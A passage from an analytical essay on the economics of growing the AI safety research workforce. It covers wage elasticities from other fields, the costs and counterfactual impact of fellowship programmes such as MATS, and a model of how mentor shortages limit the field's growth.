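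Petroleum engineering had one of the largest responses on record. After decades of little hiring, demand for petroleum engineers jumped in the early 2000s and companies raised entry-level pay. *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* (Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn, 2018) reports that the number of graduates began to climb within two or three years, and by 2012 was five times the 2005–06 level. Even if starting pay had doubled, that would imply an elasticity of about 2.3. This elasticity is for yearly graduates, and the total number of petroleum engineers must have grown more slowly. Two of the largest departments, at Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Austin, limited their expansion because they feared a later collapse in jobs, but other universities expanded.

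This is compatible with Romer's finding that engineering degrees did not grow between 1981 and 1995, because he looked at a different period and a larger field. A small specialty can grow fivefold by attracting students who would otherwise have studied another branch of engineering, even if the total number of engineers stays the same. Technical AI safety is also a small specialty within a much larger field.

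Participants in the National Academies workshop doubted that Ryoo and Rosen's model would work as well for doctorates. Doctoral training takes longer, so students have to forecast further ahead, and downturns show up in statistics only years after they begin. Research grants also pay for graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate) because projects need staff, whether or not there will be permanent jobs for them later.

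### The doubling of the NIH budget

The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, an increase of 66% after adjusting for the rising cost of research. According to *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009), a bipartisan group in Congress had wanted to double the budget over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five. The Bush administration completed the doubling and then held the budget roughly flat.

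The number of postdocs grew quickly, especially among people born abroad. In *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008), Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen found less evidence of a surge in output. American biomedical publications kept increasing at about the same pace as before, and biology and medicine's share of the country's scientific articles did not grow. They treated this comparison cautiously because nobody knows what a slower increase in funding would have produced. The quality of publications could also have changed even though their number rose steadily.

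The worst problems came after 2003. By 2007 the NIH budget was 6.6% below its 2004 level after adjusting for general inflation, or 10.9% below after adjusting for inflation in research costs. That fall was modest compared with the preceding rise, but hiring depends on a field's growth rate as well as its size. A field with 1,000 posts that loses 5% of its people a year needs 170 recruits in a year when it grows by 12%. With 1,000 posts and no growth, it needs only 50. People who started training during the boom then compete for those 50 places.

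Between 2003 and 2006 the NIH cut new awards by 20%. Researchers at risk of losing their laboratories applied repeatedly, so the number of proposals rose. By 2007 successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for each award. The number of applications is a poor measure of supply because it can rise when funding falls. The NIH also cut the number of principal investigators (scientists who lead a laboratory) on its own staff by 9%.

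Even during the boom, young scientists had trouble becoming independent. The average age at which researchers first won the NIH's standard individual grant rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005. The share of these grants going to scientists aged 35 or under fell from 22% in 1980 to 3% in 2005. The doubling of the NIH's budget neither started nor reversed this trend. Most of the new money went to established scientists, who hired postdocs to do the laboratory work.

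Freeman and Van Reenen recommended slower and steadier increases, because the cost of expanding rises faster than the speed of expansion. In the standard model, growing twice as fast costs four times as much per year. They also proposed that universities put part of each grant into a reserve to support researchers when budgets level off. Their other proposal was that funders choose the younger of two equally good applicants, who has more years left to use what the project teaches.

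### What it takes to change an established scientist's topic

Changing direction is harder for established scientists than for students, who have not yet invested in a field. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how hard it is, again using NIH data. Scientists can propose almost anything in the NIH's open competitions, but the agency also issues calls for work on particular topics, with money set aside for the winners. If changing topic took no effort, scientists would apply to these targeted calls until doing so was worth no more than applying to an open competition. Any advantage that remains therefore indicates how hard it is for them to switch.

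To measure how far each scientist would have to move, Myers compared the text of each call with the scientist's earlier publications. The method came from an algorithm that finds related articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. For two documents a and b, the similarity score is:

- Sim(a, b) = the sum, over all topics j, of w(j, a) × w(j, b)

The weight w(j, a) is high if topic j appears often in document a and in few other documents. Two papers that both discuss a rare virus at length are therefore very similar, while two that both mention cells are not.

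Myers then modelled who applied to which call, using 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a call. Only about one pairing in 1,800 resulted in an application. The model adjusted for competition, because scientists know that a large fund will attract rivals. Without that adjustment, the estimate of their interest in money would have been much too low. In one of several versions of the model reported in the appendix, a one-standard-deviation rise in similarity increased the chance of applying by about 18 in 10,000, while a one-standard-deviation rise in the money on offer increased it by about 4 in 10,000.

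The NIH would have to offer about four times as much expected funding to persuade a scientist to take a project one standard deviation further from earlier work. That distance is smaller than a move to a new discipline. For a team that has tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in the same species and testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), put the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10% more expected funding changes the similarity of a scientist's next project to past work by about 1%.

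The NIH actually paid a smaller premium. Awards from targeted calls were about 8% larger than open awards in the same research area and year, and 12 to 22% larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. Applicants to targeted calls were also more likely to win. The NIH presumably avoided paying four times as much because most applicants already worked near the topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had about 100 times as much effect on whether scientists applied as being at the 80th percentile.

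Scientists who won targeted grants kept working on the new topics afterwards, and they published at least as much as winners of open grants. Myers concluded that the targeted calls may have attracted more productive scientists, and that this may more than make up for the extra cost. In Ekerdt and Wu's model of American research as a whole, however, average ability falls as research expands. But the NIH was choosing among established scientists, many of them already successful, while a growing field also takes people who have not yet shown what they can do.

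Distance may not explain all of the fourfold price. NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls for topics that few scientists had chosen to work on. If those topics were unattractive for other reasons, moving scientists to a popular topic at the same distance would cost less.

### How much of this applies to AI safety

The American market for computer scientists is probably the most similar to AI safety of all the markets economists have studied. *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists* (Bound, Braga and colleagues) models firms that hire new graduates, technical workers from other occupations and people from abroad. AI safety organisations recruit from the same three groups. In the model, if firms in 2004 could have employed no more foreigners than in 1994, computer scientists' wages would have been 2.8 to 3.8% higher and the number of Americans in the job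 7.0 to 13.6% higher. Dividing the second change by the first gives a wage elasticity between about 2 and 5. These numbers come from simulations, so they depend on the model being roughly right.

Applied to AI safety, the estimates give quite different results for a doubling of funding, if all of it pays wages:

| Source of the estimate | Wage elasticity | Rise in researchers if safety funding doubled |
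|---|---|---|
| Physicists, 1980–84 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Aeronautical engineers, 1980–84 | 1.1 | 44% |
| Computer scientists, low end | 2 | 59% |
| Computer scientists, high end | 5 | 78% |

For junior researchers, over several years, the computer scientists are the better guide, partly because AI safety is such a small field. Freeman and Salzman report that about a third of the 70,000 to 75,000 people who graduate in engineering in the United States each year take jobs outside engineering. That is around 24,000 people, or forty times the 600 or so who work full-time on technical AI safety worldwide. Most of them couldn't do safety research, but if one in a hundred did, the field would grow by 40% in a year.

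Training for junior work also takes months and doesn't require a doctorate, so the supply of juniors can catch up with demand before a long cobweb cycle develops. Entering the field is less risky too. A biomedical postdoc who failed to win a grant in 2007 had spent a decade on specialised training, whereas a safety researcher who loses funding can usually find well-paid work in machine learning. That fallback makes people more willing to try safety research, but it also makes it easier for them to leave.

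Myers's fourfold price is probably too high for machine learning. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, and a scientist who changes topic may need new equipment. A machine learning researcher who moves into safety mostly keeps the same software and kind of computers. But joining a safety nonprofit can also mean leaving an employer and giving up shares, whereas the scientists Myers studied changed only their topic. The steep effect of topic similarity probably does apply to machine learning. Someone who already studies why language models give false answers is far easier to recruit than someone who designs recommendation systems, so the pool that responds to money is smaller than all of machine learning. Funders could also try to recruit students who have not yet specialised.

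The physicists of the 1980s are a closer match for senior AI safety researchers. Senior researchers' judgment takes years to develop, so an elasticity below 1 in the first few years after a funding increase would be unsurprising. If a large increase produced 70% more juniors and 20% more seniors, each senior would have 42% more juniors to supervise. Biomedicine in the 2000s had too few grants for the many trained people who wanted to run a laboratory, whereas AI safety funders are looking for people who can run a team.

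AI safety funding is growing much faster than the NIH budget did, so if funding levels off, hiring will drop sharply even without any cuts. People deciding whether to enter the field may well anticipate this, as the engineering students in Ryoo and Rosen's study did. A grant that guarantees a salary for three years could therefore attract more of them than the same salary promised one year at a time.

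## How many researchers do the fellowship programmes produce?

The main fellowship programmes probably send 300 to 450 people a year into AI safety work. Fellowships can increase the number of people able to do safety research, while higher pay and longer grants mostly attract people who already could. MATS, the largest programme, receives something like $140,000 in donations for each graduate who stays in the field. Nobody knows how many of these people would have entered the field anyway, so the cost of each additional researcher could be several times higher.

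### From a first course to a job

A newcomer might begin with BlueDot Impact, whose introductory courses take five or six days. Many then go on to ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London that teaches engineers how language models work and how to experiment on them. ARENA pays for travel and accommodation, and its curriculum is free online, so people who don't get a place can study alone. SPAR and AI Safety Camp offer a first research project and are part-time, remote and unpaid. SPAR took about 300 people in one round in 2025, roughly three times as many as MATS took at the time.

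The full-time fellowships come next and are much harder to get into. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, gives acceptance rates of about 3 to 10% for most of them, compared with nearly 20% for the part-time programmes. The table combines Larkin's list with the terms that MATS and Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* advertise.

| Programme | Length | Stipend | Computing budget |
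|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | up to $16,000 a month |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | about $15,000 a month |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | £15,000 in total | |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | £6,000–8,000 in total | £2,500 or more in total |
| ERA | 10 weeks | paid | research expenses covered |

The Anthropic Fellows Program is the most selective, accepting about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, or at least 32 people. Anthropic originally planned to take 10 to 15 fellows for six months each.

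About 70% of recent Pivotal fellows took a funded extension of up to six months after the main programme. At MATS about 75% continue for another 6 to 12 months, so fellows as a group spend more time in the extension than in the main programme. Someone who applied in January 2026 for MATS's summer cohort and then took an extension would finish between February and August 2027. Even the quick route into safety research can therefore take more than a year from application to job. MATS has also started a residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers with their own agenda, which pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year and takes up to 30 people a year.

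Few people go through every stage. Christopher Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine of the more advanced fellowships, and only 12% listed an earlier AI safety fellowship. The real share is probably higher, because people tend to leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles. But someone who has published machine learning papers has little reason to start with an introductory course, and can apply directly to MATS or to jobs.

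### What a falling acceptance rate shows

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The number of places grew over those three years, so the number of applicants must have grown much faster. The response rate to MATS's 2024 alumni survey implies that the first four cohorts had about 157 fellows in total. If the summer 2022 cohort was of average size, with about 40 fellows, about 120 people applied that summer, compared with more than 2,300 in summer 2025.

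The 4.3% is the share of everyone who completed the first stage of the application who got in. Of those who completed all stages, about 7% got in. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that completed applications rose 52%, from 1,454 for summer 2025 to 2,210 for summer 2026. Much of that rise probably came from MATS shortening the form, so that most people could finish it in an hour or two. MATS announced a record 2,368 applications for summer 2026, which is hardly more than the number of people who had started one the year before.

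So interest grew enormously after 2022 and may recently have levelled off at MATS. Neither trend shows how many rejected applicants could have become researchers. Applying takes little time, and *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* offers a calculator to help people see that it can be worth a few hours even when they will probably be rejected. The same people also apply to several programmes. If 2,000 people each apply to five fellowships with 100 places each, every fellowship accepts 5%, yet a quarter of the applicants could get in somewhere. Some people also reapply in later years. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 26% of its summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and mentors were more than twice as likely to want them as first-time applicants.

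The best evidence about the people MATS turns away comes from its summer 2026 selection, which MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* sets out in detail. A language model first screened out applicants who were clearly unsuitable. Another automated stage then scored the rest. For experimental research, the score was:

- 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical ability + 0.15 × soft skills

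Those who did well enough could apply to particular mentors, who ranked the people they would accept.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Took a work test or interview, or went further | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

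Mentors ranked 63 people who ended up on the waiting list. If those mentors had had time to supervise them, MATS could have made offers to them too, increasing its total offers by half. These 63 people are a better measure of unused talent than the 2,077 who didn't receive an offer, but the figure is probably too low, because most applicants never reached a mentor.

The automated score also missed some good candidates. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes 14 people who scored too low to advance, but whom MATS sent to mentors anyway because they did very well on a coding test. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had passed in the normal way. Another 14 low scorers had been trainees of Neel Nanda, who runs a separate selection process, and mentors ranked eight of them. These groups are small and unusual, so we can't assume that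 mentors would rank a third or a half of all rejected applicants.

When MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, Ryan Kidd, who co-founded the programme and runs it, wrote that many of those rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, and that some had already done safety research. But a larger applicant pool hasn't clearly produced better fellows. MATS (2026) compared mentors' ratings for four cohorts and found that the average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. Mentors may have raised their standards as fellows improved, or most of the additional applicants may have been weaker than those who would have got in before.

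Because places are limited, a higher stipend can only change who applies, not increase the number of fellows. MATS raised its stipend from $5,000 a month in autumn 2026 to $6,400 for winter 2027, and doubled the maximum computing budget for technical fellows. Both changes may attract more experienced people.

### Where the alumni go

Clay found that roughly 80% of fellowship alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay produced these figures quickly, with AI tools and without a fixed definition of safety work, and treats them as a rough guide.

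The larger problem is that the dataset includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, whom Clay estimated to be a third to a half of all alumni. It has 218 people from MATS, which had 446 alumni by late 2025. Someone who left AI safety for an ordinary software job has less reason to list a safety fellowship. If all the missing alumni had left the field, the share still in it would be 27 to 40%. That is an extreme assumption, since some successful researchers also drop old fellowships from their profiles.

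MATS's own figures are similar to Clay's. Kidd reported in late 2025 that 80% of the fellows who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety. MATS's latest figure is 75%, for fellows who finished before 2026. The fall could mean that more fellows are leaving the field, or that recent graduates are still looking for jobs. Both figures include people at frontier AI companies, where the boundary between safety and capabilities research is often unclear.

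About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded a safety organisation or team. Alumni co-founded the alignment organisation Resolution and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. A founder can add more to the supply of researchers than the average fellow, because a new organisation creates jobs for other newcomers.

In a 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skills (32 people), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). MATS concluded that connections and credentials matter more than skills, which is fair if the last three answers are added together, though respondents could choose several. Since employers rely heavily on recommendations, a fellowship can get a capable person hired without teaching them much. That still increases the number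 of working researchers, but by less if the same person would soon have entered the field anyway.

The 123 respondents were volunteers, and MATS warns that they were probably more successful than average. The survey also doesn't show clearly who employs them. In one cohort, it classed 100% of respondents as working at AI safety organisations and 91% at frontier companies, so the categories must overlap.

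### How many new researchers a year

In 2026 MATS moved from two cohorts a year to three. Its alumni count rose from 446 in late 2025 to 631 by September 2026, so two cohorts added 185 people. A third cohort of the same average size would bring the year's total to nearly 280. These are all new people, since fellows who return for a second cohort aren't counted again.

The output of the other programmes is harder to estimate. In Clay's data, the research fellowships ERA, Pivotal, PIBBSS and Apart had slightly more alumni between them than MATS, but MATS has since expanded. Clay didn't include LASR Labs, Astra or Anthropic's programme. A reasonable guess for these other programmes together is 150 to 400 places a year, which would bring the total to between 430 and 680.

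Simply adding up the places counts some people more than once. In Clay's data, 11% of alumni did another fellowship afterwards. Counting each person only at their last fellowship removes the overlap:

- 430 to 680 places × 0.89 = about 380 to 610 different people
- 380 to 610 people × 0.75 who stay in AI safety = about 290 to 450 people a year

Not all fellows are qualified researchers. Some work on policy, and some still need close supervision. MATS found that mentors rated 25 to 35% of fellows at least 8 out of 10. If fellows with that rating can work with little supervision, MATS produces 70 to 100 qualified researchers a year. Many of the others will presumably become qualified during an extension or in their first job.

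Even so, the fellowships appear to produce more people than the field gains. MATS had about 200 fellows in 2025, and at its usual retention rate about 150 of them would have stayed in AI safety. On McAleese's fitted curve, the technical field grew by only about 100 people that year. People leaving the field could explain part of the difference, and McAleese's count may also miss many new researchers. But the difference could also arise because many of the fellows were already in AI safety, or about to enter it, when they applied.

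### What each one costs

In late 2025 Kidd put the cost of each additional MATS fellow at $40,800. This seems to cover only the main programme, because the stipend and computing budget for summer 2026 came to $27,000 before housing and meals. A nine-month extension adds about $69,000 in stipend alone, at the current $7,680 a month. About three quarters of fellows take an extension, which raises the average cost to roughly $93,000 per fellow.

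Donations give a similar result. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash received in 2025, or about $104,000 for each of that year's 200 or so fellows. Some of that money was for later cohorts, so the cost per fellow in 2025 was lower. But none of these cost estimates include the time of mentors whose employers pay them.

The cost of adding one researcher to the field is the cost per fellow divided by the share of fellows who stay in AI safety, then divided again by the share of those who would not have entered otherwise. The table assumes that 75% stay.

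| Cost per fellow | If none would have entered anyway | If half would have | If four in five would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| $41,000 (main programme only) | $54,000 | $110,000 | $270,000 |
| $93,000 (with average extension) | $120,000 | $250,000 | $620,000 |
| $104,000 (2025 donations) | $140,000 | $280,000 | $700,000 |

In the earlier example, with a wage elasticity of 0.5, raising salaries cost $400,000 a year for each researcher added. Even at the highest figure, a single payment of $700,000, a fellowship is cheaper if the researcher it adds stays for two years.

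AI Safety Camp seems far cheaper than MATS. Holton (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, assumed that the camp would cost $60,000 to $300,000 a year, take about 100 participants, and turn 5 to 10% of them into researchers. These assumptions give a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 for each new researcher, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000.

These estimates are not directly comparable with those for MATS, because both programmes can count the same person. Clay found nine people who had gone directly between AI Safety Camp and MATS. If someone does the camp first, becomes a MATS fellow and then joins a safety organisation, each programme can count one new researcher, though the field has gained only one. Adding up the programmes' counts would therefore overstate how many researchers training produces, and dividing each programme's cost by its own count would understate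 the cost per researcher.

### How many would have entered anyway

An 80% retention rate doesn't show how many fellows were counterfactual entrants, people who would not have entered safety research without the programme. Selective programmes choose talented people committed to AI safety, who might have found jobs in the field anyway. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist from outside the field, found that none had published a comparison group, followed up rejected applicants or assigned places at random. The auditor argued that programmes could evaluate their past cohorts cheaply, without slowing their work.

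Most of the evidence comes from asking alumni. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% of respondents thought their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure includes people who answered only "possibly", and alumni who enjoyed a fellowship may overestimate its influence. Without the programme, some might still have become safety researchers and written different papers.

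The funder's view is similar. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that makes such grants, reports that its surveys and conversations point to large effects on people now working in AI safety. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) modelled the cost-effectiveness of several student programmes, but took the key inputs from surveys of practitioners and its staff's judgment. Such a model can show how much the results depend on the counterfactual share, but the share itself has to be estimated separately.

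Kidd argues that MATS mainly speeds people up rather than converting them. Without it, Kidd expects that junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a city with other safety researchers and email potential mentors in the hope of a reply, and that some would eventually succeed. Founders of two organisations describe different effects. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, believes that it would almost certainly not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus thought that its research agenda would probably have come about anyway, but more than a year later.

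Helping people enter the field sooner can add as many researchers as recruiting people who would never have entered it. The lasting effect on headcount is the number of people who go through each year multiplied by the extra years each spends in the field. If 200 people a year enter one year early, the field has 200 more researchers at any time. Converting 20 people a year who each stay for ten years eventually has the same effect, but it takes a decade to build up. Acceleration is therefore worth more than it first appears if the next few years will be decisive.

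A randomised trial would measure both effects. Kidd has considered one for MATS, and noted that the main risk would be to the world rather than to the applicants. Presumably a cohort picked at random from all applicants would do less useful safety research. But MATS could limit the lottery to people near the borderline. In summer 2026, it could have kept its 63 strongest candidates and drawn lots for the other 63 offers among the remaining 126 people whom mentors had ranked. This would lose little, because applications predict performance poorly. In the three cohorts that MATS studied, they explained only 8 to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings.

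With one cohort and 63 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 24 percentage points or more in the share who later work in AI safety. Pooling a year's three cohorts would lower that threshold to about 14 points, which is enough to detect a large effect but not to distinguish a small one from none.

A cheaper approach would be to follow up applicants just above and just below a cut-off. The boundary between the last offers and the first places on the waiting list would work better than the automated score that decides who reaches the mentors. Almost nobody just above the score's cut-off gets an offer, so using it would mean comparing two groups of mostly rejected people. MATS already has the names and rankings, and could check where the applicants near the offer boundary work now.

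Both designs can understate a programme's effect on the total supply of researchers. Someone who misses out on MATS may take a place at LASR Labs or Pivotal that would have gone to somebody else. The study would then find that MATS made little difference to that person's career, even if an extra place at MATS would have freed a place elsewhere for someone who went on to become a researcher. To measure the effect on the field, the programmes would have to pool their applicant lists and find out what every applicant was doing two years later.

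## Why does a shortage of mentors slow growth?

Most newcomers learn to do safety research by working under a mentor, and even a good newcomer needs years to become a mentor. A shortage of mentors therefore limits both how many people the field can train now and how many mentors it will have later. Under plausible assumptions, a field that trains all its own mentors grows by roughly 15 to 20% a year, and a jump in funding for training produces no extra mentors for about three years. But MATS turns away most of the people who offer to mentor, so the field may have enough willing mentors but too few good ones, or too few places for them.

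### What employers told MATS

The main evidence of a mentor shortage comes from 23 interviews that MATS Research conducted in late 2025. Employers short of senior researchers relied on recommendations from trusted colleagues when hiring, because a struggling recruit would need the supervision they lacked. Interviewees gave little weight to academic references, saying that every professor calls their students brilliant. A capable junior researcher whom nobody in the field knows may therefore never get the experience needed to become a mentor.

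Some larger, well-established organisations in the study had enough supervisors to take on more people but couldn't hire them because of internal limits on headcount. Neither more mentors nor donations would help in those cases.

MATS had looked into this before. yams, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, interviewed 31 people, originally to check the common claim that a lack of research leaders holds the field back. They found it "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even those often needed good managers more than people with deep insights. The study divided researchers into three types:

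- Iterators run experiments quickly, usually within an existing agenda.
- Connectors come up with new agendas.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research but are best at managing people and projects.

Frontier AI companies and organisations with fewer than ten staff mostly wanted Iterators, while organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers most. Few wanted more Connectors. In the discussion below the study, a member of its team recalled that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team commented that managers were the interpretability team's most important vacancy and that a lack of them would probably limit its growth. One of the study's team replied, estimating that one manager allows 5 to 10 more hires.

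In late 2025 employers still wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations in the newer study expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. If they are right, the shortage will become harder to fix with money. Ordinary companies train plenty of managers, and safety organisations often hire Amplifiers with little background in AI safety, but Connectors are nearly impossible to hire from outside the field. As yams and colleagues explain, people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by doing it for a long time, preferably in conversation with experts, who have little time.

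The 2024 study, like the later one, reports impressions gathered by MATS, which trains researchers. MATS chose whom to interview and has not formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up. One reader also noted that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants, since someone who could start a new organisation doesn't fill a vacancy at an existing one.

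### A model of mentors training mentors

Suppose that each mentor trains k people a year, that a share p of those people become mentors after τ years, and that a share δ of mentors leave each year. (Here δ has nothing to do with the fall in quality it stood for earlier.) If M(t) is the number of mentors at time t, then:

- yearly change in M(t) = k × p × M(t − τ) − δ × M(t)

The first term counts the people who trained τ years ago and are now becoming mentors, and the second counts the mentors who leave. If the number of mentors grows at a steady rate g, then τ years ago it was e^(−gτ) times today's number. Dividing both sides by M(t) gives:

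- g + δ = k × p × e^(−gτ)

No simple formula gives g, but a spreadsheet can compute it quickly. The first row of the table uses illustrative values, and each later row changes one of them. Because g is a continuously compounded rate, year-over-year growth is slightly higher than g.

| Values | g | Growth from one year to the next | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2, p = 0.15, τ = 3, δ = 0.05 | 14% | 16% | 4.8 |
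| Each mentor trains 3 people (k = 3) | 20% | 22% | 3.5 |
| Training takes half as long (τ = 1.5) | 18% | 20% | 3.9 |
| No mentors leave (δ = 0) | 18% | 19% | 3.9 |
| Twice as many trainees become mentors (p = 0.3) | 24% | 27% | 2.9 |
| Half as many do (p = 0.075) | 7% | 7% | 9.7 |

The delay before trainees become mentors slows growth a lot. If they could mentor immediately, g in the first row would be 25% instead of 14%.

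There is some evidence for the value of k. MATS received applications from 87 prospective mentors for its winter 2024–25 programme, and on average they wanted to supervise 2.6 fellows each. The values of p and τ are guesses, and growth depends heavily on p. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded a safety organisation or team, so it is believable that 15% become mentors. But more of MATS's mentors now choose fellows mainly for their skill at running experiments, and such fellows may be less likely to lead research later.

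McAleese's fitted growth rate for the technical field, 21% a year, is higher than the rate in the first row. The illustrative values may be too pessimistic, or the field may have recruited people who could already mentor. The number of juniors may also have grown faster than the number of mentors, which can continue for a while but leaves each mentor with more people to supervise.

In this model, money affects growth only if it changes one of the four numbers. Higher pay for existing mentors has no effect unless it keeps some of them from leaving. Paying someone else to do part of a mentor's job can raise k. MATS employs research managers who support both fellows and mentors, and it says the median mentor in winter 2023–24 reported getting 10% more done because of them. If mentors used all of that gain to take on 10% more fellows, g would rise by about 1.2 percentage points. The median mentor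 valued this support at only $3,000, so it may be one of the cheaper ways to speed up growth.

Raising k may also fail to speed growth if it lowers p. If each mentor takes three trainees instead of two but gives each less attention, and p falls from 0.15 to 0.10, then k × p is still 0.3 and the number of mentors grows no faster. The interviewees worried that quality drops when a senior researcher takes on too many juniors. In effect, they worried that p falls as k rises.

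Even when extra funding succeeds in expanding training, the number of mentors takes years to respond. Suppose doubling funding raises k from 2 to 3 without lowering p. Immediately, 50% more people start training, but for the first three years the number of mentors is the same as it would have been without the extra funding. After five years it is 16% higher, a funding elasticity of only about 0.2. The response becomes much larger later because the field is growing faster.

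### Far more people offer to mentor than MATS accepts

MATS accepted everyone who applied to mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. If a lack of mentors were holding back training, we would expect MATS to be searching for mentors instead of rejecting most applicants. Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* reports that applications to mentor at MATS were rising 2.2-fold a year and applications from fellows 1.8-fold, while the number of working researchers was growing by only 25% a year.

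The rejected applicants may not have been good enough. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, and MATS planned to take 80 fellows. Twelve advisers from safety nonprofits, AI companies, think tanks and grantmakers rated the applicants. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged at least 7 out of 10, along with some rated between 5 and 7 who added variety to the research.

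But MATS chose these cut-offs partly to get the number of fellows it wanted. With enough money and staff for 160 fellows, it could have set them lower. It is unclear how much worse the extra fellows would have done, because the advisers assessed mentors before the programme, not the researchers they later trained. MATS also accepted relatively few mentors who worked on interpretability and relatively many who worked on evaluations or on overseeing and controlling AI systems. Some rejected applicants may therefore have been good supervisors whose topic the advisers considered less urgent.

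Despite all these volunteers, MATS filled only 77 of its 80 places. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them, and it didn't fully make up the difference by giving more places to other mentors and adding new mentors from its waiting list. The shortfall is small, but with 223 requests we would expect none if most of the applicants had been acceptable.

Fellows could get much less out of a fellowship with a weaker mentor. In a survey of the summer 2023 cohort, MATS found that 61% of fellows attributed at least half of the programme's value to their mentor. But mentors often said that one benefit of taking part was gaining experience of mentoring. Accepting more mentors who lack experience might make fellowships worse for a year or two but still leave the field with more good supervisors afterwards.

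Supervising a fellow is also a much smaller commitment than hiring one. MATS pays the stipend, a research manager helps, and the mentor can stop after about three months, whereas an employer has to supervise a new hire for years. Someone who takes two fellows every winter may have no time for a permanent junior colleague, so fellowships can have plenty of mentors while employers are short of them. This seems the most likely explanation for the apparent conflict between MATS's interviews and its applications, though it suggests that further growth in fellowships will mostly increase the number of people waiting for jobs.

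Employers may be causing some of the shortage themselves. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and 7 organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and a hiring manager elsewhere routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready to advance. Yet posts stayed empty for months, and some candidates described employers who openly preferred a vacancy to the risk of a bad hire. One senior professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, the kind of role that growing organisations had told MATS they struggled to fill.

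Most of these candidates came from fields such as operations, policy, law and communications, so their experience is weak evidence about research supervisors. Many also volunteered after reading an earlier article on the same subject, and people frustrated by their job search have more reason to volunteer. Employers' caution is partly justified, since one organisation found that people with impressive operational résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials. Still, if people in a field expect the next few years to be decisive, an eight-month search for a manager is a serious delay, and at 5 to 10 hires per manager, it could hold up several other people's jobs for just as long.

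### Bringing in senior people from other fields

Recruiting people who already lead research elsewhere may be the quickest way to get more mentors. In November 2026 Anthropic took applications for a residency aimed at professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and senior engineers who want to move into AI safety. Applicants don't need a background in machine learning. A placement lasts between six weeks and six months and pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, so a six-month placement pays $175,000 to $250,000. Each resident works with an Anthropic mentor on a problem that the company's researchers have outlined, and also gets time for private study.

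Anthropic points out that many of its senior researchers began as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers. It argues that framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing matter more and more in AI research, and that senior people from other quantitative fields often already do both well. Nanda thinks that research taste often transfers poorly. Both could be right if a physicist already knows how to run a research group but needs a year or more to learn which experiments on language models are informative. The programme is too new to settle the question, which will depend on what residents do after they leave.

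Residents take up mentors' time at first, but they could start mentoring others much sooner than juniors do. Suppose one in ten trainees is a senior person from another field, and half of these seniors become mentors after a year. With the other values as in the first row of the table, g rises from 14% to 19%, about as much as if everyone's training took half as long.

The recruitment would have to continue to keep growth faster, though. If a field with 100 mentors recruited 20 more just once, it would end up about 13% larger than otherwise and then grow at the same rate as before. The gain is less than 20% because the new mentors arrive without trainees already partway to becoming mentors.

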